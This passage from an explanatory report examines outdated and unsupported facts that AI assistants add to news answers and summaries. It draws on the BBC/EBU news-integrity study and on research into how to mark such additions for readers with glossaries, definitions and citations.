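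None of these studies reports how many unsupported statements turned out to be true. That count would matter less for clinical notes than it does for news, because even a correct guess at a diagnosis may lead a doctor to skip the test that would have confirmed it.

### Outdated facts in answers about the news

The facts a model might add to a news summary are public, unlike a patient's diagnosis, but they go out of date. The broadest evidence on this comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions about the news. Journalists judged 2,709 answers and found significant problems in 45% of them. Sources were missing or did not support the answer in 31%,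 and 20% had significant errors of fact or quotation.

These error rates are for answers to questions, not for summaries. Someone who asks for a summary supplies the article and can check the result against it. When someone asks a question, the assistant chooses the documents, combines them and fills any gaps, and the person asking usually has not read them. An outdated answer can therefore arise in several ways, and the broadcasters' published examples include at least three of them.

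- **The assistant may rely on stored knowledge.** Asked who the Pope was, Gemini named Francis, more than a month after his death, without linking to any article.
- **It may contradict a source that is up to date.** Gemini described Donald Trump's second term as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information.
- **It may follow a source that is old.** Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, on the basis of a BBC article from 2006.

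Gemini's answer about Trump resembles PEGASUS calling Biden "Vice President" in 2021, and suggests that deployed products still sometimes let old knowledge override a document. The vaccine answer, by contrast, apparently repeated what the article said. It would therefore pass a test of closed-domain faithfulness, but a little outside knowledge about the date would have prevented the mistake.

The assistants improved between the BBC's first study, which used answers from December 2024, and this one. In the BBC's own evaluations, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy errors fell from 31% to 25%. In the later study, ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the figures are weak evidence about today's models.

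Errors of this kind can also damage the publisher. In a separate BBC survey, which the report describes, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. The second question was hypothetical and concerned errors, not true additions. But the answers suggest that readers hold the publisher responsible for what a model adds. The earlier calculation leaves out this harm because it covers only benefit and harm to the reader.

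The journalists found that 14% of the assistants' answers significantly lacked context for a non-expert. By their criteria, a good answer includes the background a reader needs and cites a source that supports it.

### Marking additions and citing their sources

Brackets, glossaries, pop-up definitions and citations can show readers that a fact comes from outside the document. No published experiment seems to have tested whether readers notice such marks in a machine-written summary, or whether the marks stop them from attributing the fact to the document. The available evidence is about whether people like and use these features.

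*User Experiences of the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's Evidence Summaries* is a usability study of a health website that shows a definition when the cursor passes over a bold term. Participants liked the definitions, and four wanted a glossary on every summary. Most had been unsure what "systematic review" and "randomized controlled trial" meant, so the definitions met a need, but the study did not compare pages with and without them.

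Separating an explanation from the text may make it less effective. Kerwer and colleagues compared a glossary of psychological terms with replacing the terms in the text, for instance writing "feeling safe in relationships" instead of "secure attachment". Readers were about equally satisfied with both, but replacement had some advantage for learning. However, replacement also hides the writer's interpretation, because readers can't tell that the paper used a different phrase.

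Readers may rarely follow a citation to check it. In August and colleagues' first study, participants could tick a box to receive the original paper, and did so for 14.7% of the summaries. These were paid workers who would get the link only at the end, so people with a personal interest in a subject might behave differently. The participants opened nearly every section of the summaries, which suggests that a short note in the text would reach more of them than a link to another page.

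A citation is also useful only if it supports the claim. In the broadcasters' study, 72% of Gemini's answers had significant problems with sources, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants. When ChatGPT wrongly stated that Francis was still Pope, it cited, among other sources, the Wikipedia article on Yle, the Finnish broadcaster. That link would have given readers who did not open it more reason to believe the mistake. A program that retrieves the fact first and attaches the link itself, as with the Wikidata entry for Wimblington, would avoid some of these errors.

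That would not work for an inferred diagnosis, because no outside source can confirm a guess about a particular patient. The note could instead give the evidence, for example "possible hepatic encephalopathy, inferred from altered mental status and cirrhosis; not mentioned in the call". The receiving doctor would know that nobody had made the diagnosis and could decide whether to test for it.
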